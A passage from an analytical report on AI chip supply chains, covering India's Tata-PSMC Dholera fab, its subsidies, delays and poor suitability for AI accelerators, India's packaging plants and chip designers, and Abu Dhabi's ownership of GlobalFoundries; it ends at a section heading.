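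The EUV machines alone make Musk's schedule look tight. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) cites unofficial sources that put the first delivery in mid-2027. If that machine takes a year to qualify, it would be ready just as volume production was supposed to begin. Musk says that ASML and other suppliers are speeding up his deliveries, but ASML already expects more orders than it can fill, so earlier deliveries to one buyer may mean later deliveries to another. If Terafab came anywhere near its dates, it would prove that very large spending can work. But it is a project in the United States with Intel as a partner, so its success would strengthen a state that any chip coalition would already include.

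AI can help more at some stages than others. Blaschitz recommends building a digital copy of a fab and testing it before construction starts, so that engineers find mistakes while they are still cheap to fix. He also says that experience saves time, since Taiwanese builders need only about half the detail that Western drawings contain. AI might supply some of that experience. It might also choose better experiments when yields are low, which could save a newcomer many months. But each experiment still needs a real wafer to go through the line, which takes around three months on an advanced process. Engineers can run many wafers side by side, but an experiment that depends on the result of another has to wait for it. AI also can't do physical work such as pouring concrete or polishing ASML's mirrors, at least until robots are much better.

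Timing limits this objection further, because an AI good enough to transform chipmaking is roughly what would push governments into an agreement. If it arrives in 2028, it will be too late to help a fab produce by the end of that year and could only shorten the ramp that follows. AI could make the most difference in the second window, by helping a slow first-time owner move at closer to VSMC's speed.

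If AI sped up construction and learning, a newcomer could become a supplier sooner, but others could also replace it sooner. For example, if AI let rivals replace the previous section's hypothetical packaging site in nine months instead of 18, the loss from its closure would fall by 60%, to 0.10 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.05 years of output.

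## What will India's Dholera fab make, and could it make AI chips?

India's first commercial fab is under construction at Dholera, in the western state of Gujarat. Its owner, Tata Electronics, is part of the Tata conglomerate and has never run a fab. The company plans to start making mature-node chips there in 2028 and eventually process 50,000 wafers a month. Dholera could make some of the small chips that surround an accelerator in a server, but an accelerator made there would use far too much electricity to compete.

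### Who owns it and who pays

Tata Electronics owns the whole project, and the technology comes from Powerchip Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (PSMC), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. TrendForce's *PSMC Assists Tata in Fab Establishment through Technology Transfer* (2024) reports that PSMC's chairman, Frank Huang, said the company would transfer technology rather than invest, and that India would be entirely responsible for running the plant.

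Indian taxpayers will cover about half of the fab's cost, which India Semiconductor Mission's *Scheme statistics* lists as ₹915 billion, or about $11 billion when Tata announced the project. The central government signed an agreement in March 2025 to pay ₹340 billion, half of the "eligible" project cost, according to SCC Online. Gujarat State Electronics Mission's *Gujarat Semiconductor Policy* adds 40% of the amount the central government approves.

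| Payer | ₹ billion | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Central government | 340 | 37% |
| Gujarat (calculated from its policy) | 136 | 15% |
| Tata (the remainder) | 439 | 48% |

Huang and DIGITIMES Asia's *Tata-PSMC wafer fab to produce first Indian chip by 2026* both put the government share at 70%. This is probably compatible with the other figure. Half of the eligible cost plus 40% of that half is 70% of the eligible cost, but about a quarter of the project's cost does not seem to be eligible.

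Tata's share of the cost may also have grown. At the exchange rate Bloomberg used in July 2026, ₹915 billion was worth only about $9.5 billion, and most of the machines come from abroad. If the subsidy is fixed in rupees, Tata has to cover the difference.

### What PSMC transfers and what it keeps

PSMC licenses its 28, 40, 55, 90 and 110nm processes to Tata, according to Taipei Times (2024). Tata Electronics (2024) says PSMC will help design and build the fab and send engineers to get the processes working. PSMC also trains Tata's staff in Taiwan. About 300 Indian graduates were there in September 2026, according to The New Indian Express's *Tata Electronics' Dholera fab, Assam packaging plant on track* (2026).

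PSMC is selling its know-how to Tata, a future competitor. DIGITIMES Asia describes such sales, which PSMC calls "Fab IP", as a new source of income for the company, which faces growing competition from Chinese foundries. Tata pays as the work reaches agreed milestones, and PSMC expects a total profit of more than NT$20 billion (roughly $600 million), according to the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes. PSMC therefore has a good reason to finish the transfer, but much less reason to care whether the fab makes money afterwards.

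PSMC keeps its six fabs in Taiwan and its existing customers. It also makes interposers for AI chips and stacks memory wafers, but neither appears in the published descriptions of the licence. The full contract doesn't seem to be public, so it could include more than the companies have announced.

The most advanced process in PSMC's licence to Tata is 28nm, and Huang has spoken of moving later to 22nm, a modest improvement. To reach the 3nm to 5nm processes that AI accelerators use, Tata would need a different licensor or many years of its own research.

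### The schedule so far

India's cabinet approved the project in early 2024, and Outlook Business' *Cabinet Approves Tata Group's Rs 1.18 Lakh Crore Semiconductor Fab* said construction of the 28nm fab would begin within 100 days. Prime Minister Narendra Modi laid the foundation stone in March, and Huang promised a first chip, at 28nm, by the end of 2026. But Tata and PSMC did not sign their final contract until September 2024, and PSMC's engineers apparently surveyed the site only after that.

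Both the date and the node have since changed. In July 2026, Sachdev and Phartiyal's Bloomberg article *Tata Electronics to launch India's first chip fab using older technology* cited unnamed people who expected the fab to start mostly at 90nm. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that week that commercial operations should begin in mid-2028, about 18 months later than Tata had planned.

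Tata replied that the plan "was always to start with 55nm and 90nm, followed by 28nm". That is hard to reconcile with what the group's chairman wrote in the parent company's annual report for the year to March 2025: "We have chosen to start our chip journey at the 28nm node." However, the 2024 licence did include the older nodes, and PSMC told Bloomberg that new fabs commonly begin with mature processes and gradually add newer ones. The change is sensible for a newcomer, but it means the promise of a 28nm start was wrong.

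In November, a visiting reporter counted more than a dozen cranes above the site, according to Hindustan Times' *Can Dholera become India's next industrial hub?*. That month, Srinivas Sathya, who runs Tata Electronics' supply chain, said machines would start arriving in 2027, according to Financial Express' *Equipment to make up about half of Tata Electronics' $11-bn chip fab*. On 3 December, Asianet Newsable (2026) carried a statement that the fab was on track to meet its commitments. Tata's chief executive, Randhir Thakur, had said almost the same thing in September. Both statements must refer to a revised schedule, because a fab whose machines start arriving in 2027 can't make chips by the end of 2026.

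The new date looks demanding when compared with the schedule of VSMC, the new Singapore fab described in the previous section. VSMC produced its first samples 11 months after its first machine arrived, and expects to reach volume production 14 to 17 months after the machine's arrival. If Dholera's first machine arrives in January 2027 and Tata matches this pace, volume production would begin between March and June 2028, just in time for the minister's date. If the machine arrives in December 2027, it would begin between February and May 2029.

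Tata will find it hard to match that pace, because VSMC's Taiwanese parent had run fabs for decades. Sathya said Tata needs more than 5,000 engineers and technicians for Dholera and its packaging plant in Assam. He described "quite a chasm" between India's talent pool and what the industry requires. He hopes AI will help India leapfrog its rivals, but his presentation put the possible gains at 5% on yield and 5% on machine uptime, which would raise the fab's profits much more than they would bring forward its opening.

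### How far to trust the dates

India's earlier attempts at chipmaking are a reason for caution. In the 1980s the government set up Semiconductor Complex Limited at Mohali, in Punjab. A fire in 1989 destroyed much of the plant, and it never became a large commercial producer. SemiAnalysis' *India's semiconductor scam*, a polemical newsletter article, puts the plant's output at a few hundred wafers a month at most. The Mohali site still exists as a laboratory, and was on Tata's list of partners in September.

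An earlier plan for a fab at Dholera failed. The mining group Vedanta and the Taiwanese electronics maker Foxconn chose the site, according to BW Businessworld's *Vedanta Foxconn semiconductor fabs to be set up in Gujarat*. They struggled to find an established chipmaker that would license them a manufacturing process, and Foxconn left the venture in July 2023. Another plan, for a 65nm fab with Israel's Tower Semiconductor, also stalled.

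Tata's project has got much further than either of these. It has a licensor, a signed subsidy agreement and a large building, so it will probably produce chips eventually. The record is a better reason to doubt the fab's dates than to doubt that it will open.

In March 2024, production was due to start in 33 months. By July 2026, 28 months later, it was still due in 23 months, so the project had come only 10 months closer to production. At that rate, production would begin in late 2031, but this is probably too pessimistic because much of the early delay came before the contract and the building work, and those problems won't recur. Volume production in 2029 seems a reasonable guess, with full output in the early 2030s.

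Financial concerns could delay the fab further. Tata Sons, the group's holding company, has begun to review businesses whose losses worried one of its directors, and Mint's *Tata Sons reviews Air India, Tata Digital and Tata Electronics* reported in November that Dholera was expected to be reviewed next. The subsidies are a strong reason to continue even if Tata reviews the fab, but it could buy machines more slowly and expand the fab in stages, as chipmakers often do when demand is uncertain.

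### Partners, and one possible customer

The many partnerships Tata announced in 2026 are easy to mistake for sales. The New Indian Express describes 16 agreements planned for a trade fair in September as memoranda of understanding, which record what two companies intend to do, usually without binding them to do it. An order would fix a quantity, a price and a delivery date, and would cost money to cancel.

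| Partner | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands) | Provide chipmaking technology and equipment | Strategic agreement, May 2026 |
| Fujifilm (Japan) | Invest about ₹7 billion, in phases, in a materials plant at Dholera | Memorandum, September 2026 |
| Sumitomo Chemical (Japan) | Supply light-sensitive coatings and high-purity chemicals, and look into making them in Gujarat | Memorandum, September 2026 |
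| Nexperia (Netherlands) | Prepare to have its power switches made at Dholera | Memorandum, September 2026 |

Asianet Newsable gives the terms of the September agreements. ASML's agreement came earlier, on 16 May, according to India Briefing's *Setting up a semiconductor fabrication plant in India*. The agreement may well have led to firm orders, since machines are due to arrive next year, but the companies have not announced how many ASML will deliver.

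Three of these four partners are suppliers, so they make the fab more likely to work but won't buy its chips. Nexperia is the closest to a customer, but "prepare" is still short of an order. It makes MOSFETs, simple switches that control the flow of power in cars and electronics. L&T Semiconductor, an Indian chip designer, has agreed only to explore making its chips there. VSMC, by contrast, had customers for all of its capacity by the time it opened. Tata may have private contracts, but no customer has publicly committed to a number of wafers.

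### An AI processor at 90nm or 28nm

Tata's 2024 announcement listed "high-performance computing logic" among the fab's products and AI among its markets. The government describes the products more plainly as power-management chips, logic and display drivers.

An old process can perform the same calculations as a new one, but it needs far more silicon and electricity. The standard estimate of the difference comes from *AI Chips* (2020), by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The paper takes a hypothetical large 5nm processor and calculates what the same number of transistors would cost to make and run at older nodes. Production cost covers design, fabrication and packaging. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's figures.

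| 2020 estimate, per equivalent processor | 90nm | 28nm | 5nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $3,877 | $740 | $426 |
| Electricity for one year | $9,667 | $2,320 | $194 |
| Production plus three years of electricity | about $32,900 | about $7,700 | about $1,000 |
| Wafers needed | about 1.5 | about 0.16 | about 0.014 |

In under five months, the electricity to run the 90nm chips costs more than the chips cost to make. Over three years, they cost about 33 times as much as the 5nm processor, and the 28nm version costs nearly eight times as much. Making the chips cheaper, for example with a subsidy, hardly helps, because even if the 90nm chips were free, three years of electricity would still cost $29,000.

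The "equivalent processor" at 90nm would need about 100 chips of the original size to hold its transistors. Nvidia's largest 90nm graphics chip, launched in 2006, had 681 million transistors. The B200 has 208 billion, about 300 times as many.

The estimates also show how little AI computing the whole fab could produce. At full output, Dholera would process 600,000 wafers a year. If all of them were 90nm AI chips, they would hold as many transistors as about 5,700 wafers at 5nm, which TSMC could match by making fewer than 500 wafers a month. If Dholera used only its 28nm process, its output would be equivalent to about 4,500 5nm wafers a month, but the electricity bill would still be 12 times as high as with 5nm chips.

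The model overestimates old nodes in one respect, because it leaves out the time and energy needed to move data between all the extra chips, which would probably slow the system badly. But it may underestimate them in another, because it compares general-purpose processors, and a chip designed for one kind of calculation can do much better. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a 28nm chip that entered service in 2015, ran the company's AI models well. However, it could only run models that Google had already trained on other hardware, and those models were tiny by today's standards. Dholera could make a chip like this for a camera or a factory robot, but a company training a frontier model would have no reason to buy it.

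Prices have changed since 2020, and an AI company pays Nvidia far more than production cost. A buyer under sanctions might therefore accept a 28nm chip if it could get nothing better. China would be the obvious buyer, but it already has far more 28nm capacity than Dholera will have, as well as Huawei's more advanced accelerators. So a coalition would have little reason to worry about AI processors from Dholera.

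The older node is also a problem for Tata's finances. Khan and Mann put the 2020 price of a 90nm wafer at about $1,650. At that price, a fab running at full capacity would bring in about $990 million a year, and Sathya expects running costs of about $500 million. If those costs exclude the building and machines, Tata would need nearly 11 years of full output to recover its 48% of the investment, before interest. With the same running costs and the 2020 price of a 28nm wafer, about $2,900, it would need a little over four years. Tata therefore has a strong reason to reach 28nm as soon as it can, whatever it makes first.

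### The other chips in an AI server

A server also contains many chips much simpler than its accelerators. A B200 can draw about 1,000 watts at less than one volt, which means a current of more than 1,000 amps. Dozens of power chips around it convert electricity from a higher voltage and keep the supply steady. Other chips run the fans, read the temperature sensors and let an operator restart the machine remotely. A fab with processes from 28nm to 110nm could make many of these chips.

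| Part | Could Dholera make it? | Who makes it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Power-management chips and switches | Yes, some kinds; they are in its plans | Infineon, Texas Instruments, Monolithic Power Systems, Renesas and others |
| Microcontrollers for fans and sensors | Yes; they are in its plans | NXP, Renesas, STMicroelectronics, Microchip and others |
| Controllers for managing servers remotely | Some, once 28nm works | Mostly ASPEED of Taiwan, which has TSMC make them |
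| Interposers | Probably, with extra equipment and know-how; not in its published plans | TSMC, UMC and PSMC |

A shortage of cheap chips can halt production of an expensive product. In October 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese packaging plant after the Dutch government took control of the company. Nexperia's parts often cost only a few cents, but Honda had to cut car production in North America within weeks. Other companies make similar parts, but carmakers had to test and approve them before switching. A server maker could have the same problem if it relied on a single supplier for a power chip.

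But Nexperia was already a leading supplier of these parts, and its customers had designed them into their products over many years. Dholera will start with no such customers. Server makers can also protect themselves more easily, because the parts are tiny and cost very little compared with a B200. A company could stockpile a year's supply for a small fraction of what it spends on accelerators.

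### Dholera on the four tests

Dholera's share of AI chip inputs is zero today and will stay close to zero until at least 2028. Its share of ordinary chips will also be small. SemiAnalysis put world production at about 10.23 million wafers a month. Dholera's 50,000 a month would be about 0.5% of that, or about 1.1% if the world figure is measured in smaller 200mm wafers, as such figures often are.

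Interposers could change this most. Suppose Tata obtained the technology and used a fifth of its capacity, or 120,000 wafers a year, to make them. That would be about 9% of the world's 2026 capacity for CoWoS-type packaging, which DIGITIMES put at 1.3 million wafers. If rivals needed a year to replace this supply and buyers had three months of stock, losing it would reduce AI chip output by 0.09 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.07 years' worth, or about three and a half weeks' worth. This estimate is generous because packaging capacity will have grown a great deal by the time Dholera reaches full capacity.

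A year may also be an overestimate. PSMC already has every process it licenses to Tata, and the equipment is easier to get than the equipment for advanced chips. None of these nodes needs ASML's EUV machines, and Nikon and Canon also sell lithography machines for many of the layers. Customers would have to approve chips from another fab, which might take several months for a server and longer for a car, but they wouldn't have to wait for new technology.

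Dholera's strongest claim to being essential is that India could withdraw the fab's chips. An Indian company owns the fab and the Indian government is paying for a large part of it, so Delhi could stop its exports more easily than most hosts of a foreign-owned plant could. Foreign firms would still have some influence through spare parts, chemicals and the licence. Even with complete control, India could not stop PSMC from offering Dholera's customers the same processes in Taiwan. Tata Electronics said in 2024 that PSMC's capacity there was more than 2.1 million wafers a year, compared with the 600,000 planned for Dholera.

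## Do India's packaging plants and subsidies lead to a stronger position?

India's packaging plants are much further along than its fab. Five were in commercial production by September 2026, and a sixth, Tata's in Assam, was making pilot chips by October. None of them joins an AI processor to its memory. Micron's plant comes closest to the AI supply chain because it finishes ordinary memory that can go into AI servers, but Micron supplies the wafers and could finish them elsewhere. India's chip designers would be harder to replace than any of these plants, but many work for foreign companies, so the Indian government would find it difficult to withhold their work.

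### What the plants make

The Indian government has approved 12 chip projects, nine of them packaging plants. Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* gives the status of each in mid-September. The table covers the five most prominent packaging plants.

| Plant and owner | Product | Capacity | Latest status | Named customer | Does its output go into AI servers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
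| Sanand, Gujarat: Micron (United States) | DRAM and NAND memory | Tens of millions of chips in 2026, hundreds of millions in 2027 | Commercial production since February | Dell, for laptops | Probably some |
| Sanand: Kaynes Semicon (India) | Power modules | 6.33 million chips a day | Commercial production since March | AOS (United States) | Unlikely |
| Sanand: CG Semi (over 92% owned by India's CG Power) | Chips for cars, factories, telecoms and power | 200–300 million a year | Commercial production since July | None | Possibly some power or control chips |
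| Jagiroad, Assam: Tata Electronics (India) | Chips and modules for cars, phones and telecoms | 48 million a day | Pilot production | Qualcomm, for car modules | No server customer announced |
| Jewar, Uttar Pradesh: HCL (India) and Foxconn (Taiwan) | Chips that control screens | 36 million a month | Under construction, production due in 2027 | None | No |

The other two plants in production, CDIL's in Punjab and Suchi Semicon's in Gujarat, opened on 17 September and package simple devices such as power switches.

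Tata's plant is the largest of the nine, but it is unlikely to reach full output before 2028. Assam's chief minister said in early October that pilot production had begun and that the prime minister would probably open the plant in December or January, according to The Sentinel's *PM Modi Likely to Inaugurate Jagiroad Semiconductor Plant in December* (2026). In mid-November, the first of two main production buildings was complete and work on the second had begun, Financial Express reported. Tata doesn't seem to have announced a commercial start since then. Indian Defense News' *48 Million Chips A Day* (2026) reports that officials expect the plant to need one to two years after a commercial start to scale up and get customers' approval.

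Reports of CG Semi's capacity differ widely. *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat* (Stan, 2026) gives 200 million chips a year at launch, and Hindustan Times gives 300 million at peak. *India strengthens chip manufacturing as CG Semi begins commercial production* (The Tech Portal, 2026) gives an initial 15 million a day, or about 5.5 billion a year if the plant runs every day. It also reports that the company aims to make 4.7 billion a year within five years, which equals 15 million a day over 313 working days. The daily figure therefore looks like a target rather than present capacity. It may include output from the second plant that CG Semi is building (Prokerala, *PM Modi to launch Gujarat's new chip facility*, 2026).

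The number of chips a plant packages is a poor guide to its importance. Tata's plant would package 17.5 billion chips a year if it ran at capacity every day. It costs ₹271 billion, or about 16 US cents per chip of yearly capacity. Plants that cheap per chip handle small, simple packages in very large numbers, whereas Nvidia ships only millions of accelerators a year.

### Is any of this advanced packaging?

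India Semiconductor Mission's *Semiconductor Assembly, Testing, Marking and Packaging (ATMP)* defines an advanced category for subsidies that covers 2.5D and 3D packaging (chips side by side on an interposer, or stacked), wafer-level packaging, combinations of different kinds of chip, and advanced substrates, the boards at the base of a package. The category does not include flip chip alone, which mounts a chip face down on small metal bumps instead of connecting it with wires. News reports often use a looser standard and say that Tata and CG Semi do advanced packaging because both use flip chip.

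Tata's "system-in-package" line puts several chips in one package and might qualify. But the Qualcomm modules planned for it run car dashboards and entertainment systems, and need far fewer connections than a processor and its HBM. Kaynes also makes multi-chip modules. It has shipped India's first commercially packaged one to AOS, an American maker of power chips, according to Borecraft's *India's chip fabs are arriving without a supply chain to feed them*, an AI-assisted blog post. Power modules of this kind usually combine power switches with the chips that control them, often to drive a motor.

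Flip-chip experience is still useful because AI accelerators also use the technique to connect the processor to the interposer and the interposer to the board below. A company that had packaged car chips this way for several years would be better prepared for AI work than a beginner, though the connections beside an HBM stack are much closer together than those on a car chip.

India's closest project to advanced packaging for AI is in Odisha, where the American company 3D Glass Solutions plans to start commercial production by August 2028 and reach full volume in August 2030. Its targets include 13,200 modules a year that stack or combine different kinds of chip. If every module held a processor as powerful as an Nvidia H100, a year's output would match the computing power Nvidia shipped in about ten hours in late 2025.

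The plant's 69,600 glass panels a year could matter more. A manufacturer can cut many substrates from one panel, and several chipmakers hope glass will replace the resin boards under large AI packages because it stays flatter when hot. If glass became standard and Odisha supplied much of it, India would have a real share of an accelerator input. But the market is unproven, and an American company would still own the technology and could build another plant elsewhere.

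### Which memory does Micron package?

A Micron plant that packages DRAM is not necessarily part of the accelerator supply chain, even though Micron is one of the three main HBM makers and HBM consists of DRAM chips.

The evidence suggests that India's packaging plants and subsidies do not lead to a stronger position. Evertiq's *Micron opens semiconductor assembly and test facility in India* (2026) describes a plant in Sanand that turns DRAM and NAND wafers into finished memory and storage products. The first modules went to Dell for laptops made in India. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind used with AI chips, needs different machines because Micron has to thin the memory chips, stack them and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. Micron began building a separate plant for HBM packaging in Singapore in January 2025, so the Sanand plant probably handles no HBM today.

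Micron's Sanand plant may still supply AI servers. AI servers use NAND drives to store training data and ordinary DRAM for the general-purpose processors that feed the accelerators. The New Indian Express' *Cabinet approves Rs 1.27 lakh crore for Semicon India 2.0* lists data centres, mobile devices and cars among the markets for Sanand's products. *Micron to assemble "hundreds of millions" of memory chips at Sanand, Gujarat* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in September that the plant was shipping to customers across the world and could already make more than enough memory for all the laptops sold in India. India's laptop market is a small part of world demand for memory.

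The wafers packaged at Sanand come from Micron's "global manufacturing network" (Micron, 2026), whose fabs are in Taiwan, Japan, Singapore and the United States. If India blocked exports from Sanand, Micron would lose the stock inside the plant and some packaging capacity. It could then send new wafers to its packaging plants elsewhere in Asia, which would leave India's expensive cleanroom with nothing to package.

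Micron is also spending far more on fabs elsewhere. Computer Weekly's *Micron opens $2.75bn chip assembly plant in India* puts Micron's new NAND fab in Singapore at $24 billion, nearly nine times the cost of Sanand. Micron said in 2023 that it would pay at most $825 million of Sanand's $2.75 billion. The central government and Gujarat would pay the other 70%, even though India does not control the plant.

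HBM packaging would make Sanand more important, but perhaps by less than one might expect. If Micron, which has 18% of the market, moved half of its HBM packaging there, the plant would handle about 9% of the world's supply, the same share as in the example of interposers from Dholera. With the same replacement time and stocks, losing the plant would again eliminate about three and a half weeks of AI chip output. Micron would also have to choose to package that much of its most profitable product at one new plant.

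### What the subsidies can buy

India's first chip programme began in December 2021 with a budget of ₹760 billion, then about $10 billion. Its subsidy rates for fabs originally depended on the node. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves modifications in Programme for Development of Semiconductors* describes the later change to 50% of project cost for fabs at every node and 50% for packaging plants. The government pays its share as the company spends its own money, so a stalled project should not use up the whole subsidy.

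The 12 approved projects are worth about ₹1.64 trillion, and Tata's fab and packaging plant make up 72% of that, so trouble at one company would affect most of the programme. Subsidising half of the ₹1.64 trillion would take more than the entire budget, so the first fund is probably almost fully committed, even allowing for costs that don't qualify.

The cabinet approved a second programme in July 2026, with ₹1.28 trillion ($13.3 billion) for chip design, equipment and supply chains as well as new plants. Sachdev and Phartiyal report that the programme applies only to future investment, so Tata can't use it to recover what it has already committed at Dholera. The budget is 68% larger than the first programme's in rupees but only about a third larger in dollars, which matters because most chipmaking machines are imported.

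*Semicon 2.0 Gets the Big Things Right* (Kotasthane, 2026) compares the two programmes. The rates are the central government's, and states may add their own.

| Type of project | First programme, after the 2022 change | Second programme |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon fabs | 50% | 40% |
| Advanced packaging | 50% | 35% |
| Conventional packaging | 50% | 25% |
| Equipment and materials | No separate scheme | 30%, plus production incentives for equipment |
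| Research and training | No separate fund | Up to 75% |
| Chip design | Repaid up to half of costs, within a cap | Seed money, shareholdings or loans repaid from royalties |

Even the larger budget is small beside the cost of advanced fabs. TSMC's 2024 plan for its first three fabs in Arizona came to more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. India's whole second programme would cover about 60% of one. At the 40% subsidy rate, the government would contribute about $9 billion to a fab at that price, leaving a little over $4 billion for everything else. India could afford to subsidise one leading-edge fab if it gave up most of its other plans.

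A bigger obstacle is finding a company to build an advanced fab. The India Semiconductor Mission requires applicants for fab subsidies to own or license a production-ready process. Hindustan Times reports that the mission's second programme includes a roadmap to 3nm and 2nm. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel mass-produce chips near those nodes. A subsidy could attract one of them to India, but the company would keep the know-how.

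The programme will also come too late for an early AI agreement. According to India Semiconductor Mission's *Semicon 2.0*, the Mission was inviting applications for fabs, packaging, and equipment and materials in late November, and companies have three years from the guidelines' publication to apply. A fab announced in mid-2027 that matched VSMC's pace in Singapore would start volume production in early 2030.

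Packaging plants are quicker to build, and the new subsidy rates favour advanced packaging. A ₹10 billion plant, the minimum size, would get ₹3.5 billion for advanced packaging and ₹2.5 billion for conventional work. That difference might persuade an experienced packager to build an advanced line. It probably won't bring in accelerator work by itself, because companies such as Nvidia decide where their processors and memory are packaged together, and they would want to see the line work well first.

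### What India still imports

According to India Semiconductor Mission's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Ecosystem*, the second programme pays 30% of the cost of factories that make wafers, photomasks (the stencils for printing circuits), light-sensitive coatings, substrates, chemicals and gases. These are broadly what the industry lacks. The blog Borecraft claims that tools, chemicals, gases and wafers still come almost entirely from abroad. It gives no import figures, but Tata's choice of partners supports the general point.

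The partners for machines and packaging materials include ASMPT of Singapore, Besi of the Netherlands and Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company that also makes the insulating film used in most high-end substrates. The New Indian Express also names a few Indian partners, including the industrial gas supplier Inox Air Products. Sumitomo Chemical will supply Dholera with chemicals including hydrogen peroxide and sulphuric acid, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tata Electronics Accelerates Dholera Semiconductor Fab Development* (2026). India already makes chemicals like these in bulk for other industries, but chipmakers need much purer grades because ordinary ones would ruin the wafers.

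Much of the process knowledge comes from abroad too. More than 75 engineers from the Philippines, South Korea, the United States and Malaysia moved to Gujarat to help build CG Semi's plant, and some of its Indian workers trained in Malaysia, according to ChinaTechNews' *Engineers from 4 countries & India's young workforce* (2026). Financial Express reports that Tata has hired experts from 14 or 15 countries. This dependence should fade fastest, because the Indian staff keep what they learn after the foreign engineers leave, whereas replacing imported machines will take much longer.

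India's dependence on imports weakens its leverage because it makes retaliation easy. If India withheld packaged chips, Micron could stop sending wafers, and Japan and the Netherlands could stop supplying materials and machines. Self-reliance, the second programme's official aim, would reduce that risk and make an Indian threat more credible. But India would still need a product that AI companies couldn't get elsewhere.

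### Could India withhold its chip designers?

India's best candidate for such a product is design work. Since 2021 the Indian government has said that the country has up to 20% of the world's chip-design engineers. This is a promotional figure, and officials usually quote it without explaining how it was calculated. Even half that share would be far above India's share of any step in making accelerators.

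Many of these engineers work for foreign companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Kumar reports that Micron has more than 7,000 employees in India, with engineering centres in Hyderabad and Bengaluru. Its Indian engineers helped design its latest generations of DRAM and NAND, according to Asianet Newsable's *Micron's Gujarat plant to produce hundreds of millions of chips yearly*. Micron can therefore have a chip partly designed in Hyderabad, made in Taiwan and packaged in Gujarat while keeping control of every stage.

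If India ordered all this work to stop, fabs would keep making existing chips, because those designs are already finished, but the next generation would be delayed. If a new accelerator normally took a team two years, losing a fifth of the engineers at the start would stretch that to two and a half years, assuming the rest worked at the same pace. The delay could be longer if the missing engineers knew things that nobody else did, or shorter if the company moved them abroad or hired replacements. Six months is a serious delay in AI, but AI companies could keep buying the previous model in the meantime.

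The United States set a precedent for withholding labour in October 2022, when it required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese fabs make advanced chips. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. India could write a similar rule, but enforcing it would harm India much more than the American rule harmed the United States. The American engineers could keep working for customers elsewhere. An Indian rule against Nvidia or Micron would put thousands of Indians out of work, while the companies would keep the designs and their other engineers. Many of the best Indian engineers would probably accept a transfer abroad.

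Delhi would have more control over designs that Indians own. The first programme aimed to support 100 design start-ups but approved only 24 projects, according to Kotasthane. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0* lists products such as drones, surveillance cameras, smart meters and LED drivers, along with unspecified "AI systems". The second programme goes further by making C-DAC, a state research body, a co-owner of the designs for chips that the government considers strategic, which would give the state a legal right to withhold them. Kotasthane warns that venture capital funds avoid companies that don't fully own their designs, so the rule may discourage the start-ups most likely to produce something valuable.

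If an Indian company designed a competitive accelerator, India could refuse to license the design. But the company would still need American design software, Korean memory and, most likely, TSMC to make the chip.

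## Has Gulf sovereign money bought control over chipmaking?

India is building its first commercial fab at home. Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), instead bought into GlobalFoundries in 2009, a company that already had fabs. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, owned about 73% of GlobalFoundries in late May 2026. GlobalFoundries plans to make a part for AI accelerators from 2028, so it is the best test of whether a Gulf state can become hard to replace by buying a chipmaker.

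Gulf sovereign money has not bought control over chipmaking so far. Mubadala can choose most of GlobalFoundries' directors, but all the company's fabs are outside the Gulf, and the US government has more power than Mubadala over what the American ones export. Gulf governments have plans for chip design and assembly at home, but no large fab seems to be under construction there.

### Seventeen years of paying for fabs

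In 2009 the American processor designer AMD moved its factories into a new company, GlobalFoundries, because it wanted to stop paying for them. An Abu Dhabi state investor was the new company's main backer. GlobalFoundries began with AMD's factories in Dresden, Germany, and AMD's plan for another in Malta, New York. Morningstar's *GLOBALFOUNDRIES Inc* lists two large additions, Chartered Semiconductor of Singapore in 2009 and IBM's chip business in 2015. That business was losing so much money that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it.

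AMD gave up its remaining share of GlobalFoundries on 4 March 2012, according to a German subsidiary's accounts (GlobalFoundries, 2025). Abu Dhabi then owned 100% of the company and had as much freedom as it would ever have to decide where to build. Around 2010 it had planned a fab in Abu Dhabi, with production to start mid-decade, but it put the project on hold and never built it. New York and Dresden already had engineers, suppliers and subsidies, so each dollar invested there probably produced more chips.

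Abu Dhabi also stopped funding development of the most advanced chips. GlobalFoundries had licensed a 14nm process from Samsung in 2014, after struggling with its own, and then developed a 7nm process with the help of former IBM engineers. In August 2018 it abandoned 7nm because it expected too few customers to justify spending billions of dollars on volume production. AMD took its 7nm orders to TSMC. If GlobalFoundries had continued and succeeded, Abu Dhabi might now own most of a rival to TSMC in manufacturing AI accelerators. Success was far from certain, though, since Samsung and Intel have both struggled to win customers from TSMC.

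GlobalFoundries' *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) shows that Mubadala converted about $10.1 billion it had lent the company into equity in 2021, and that the company's accumulated losses were $12.4 billion at the end of 2025. GlobalFoundries has never paid a dividend, so Mubadala can only take money out by selling shares, which reduces its voting power.

Mubadala has been selling its GlobalFoundries shares quickly. A sale in March 2026 brought in about $1.1 billion, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares* (2026) puts the proceeds of another in May at about $1.8 billion. Mubadala (2026) says it sold 22 million shares in May, which works out at about $82 each. By mid-October the price had fallen to about $49. Over the same months the US government became a shareholder.

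| Date | Mubadala's stake | US government's stake |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 100% | None |
| End of 2025 | 81% | None |
| March 2026 | 77% | None |
| Late May 2026 | 73% | About 1% |
| October 2026 | Perhaps 68–70% | 7%, under the new agreement |

Mubadala's October figure is an estimate. It assumes that GlobalFoundries issues new shares to the US government, which would dilute existing shareholders, and that Mubadala has sold nothing since May.

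### What Mubadala can decide

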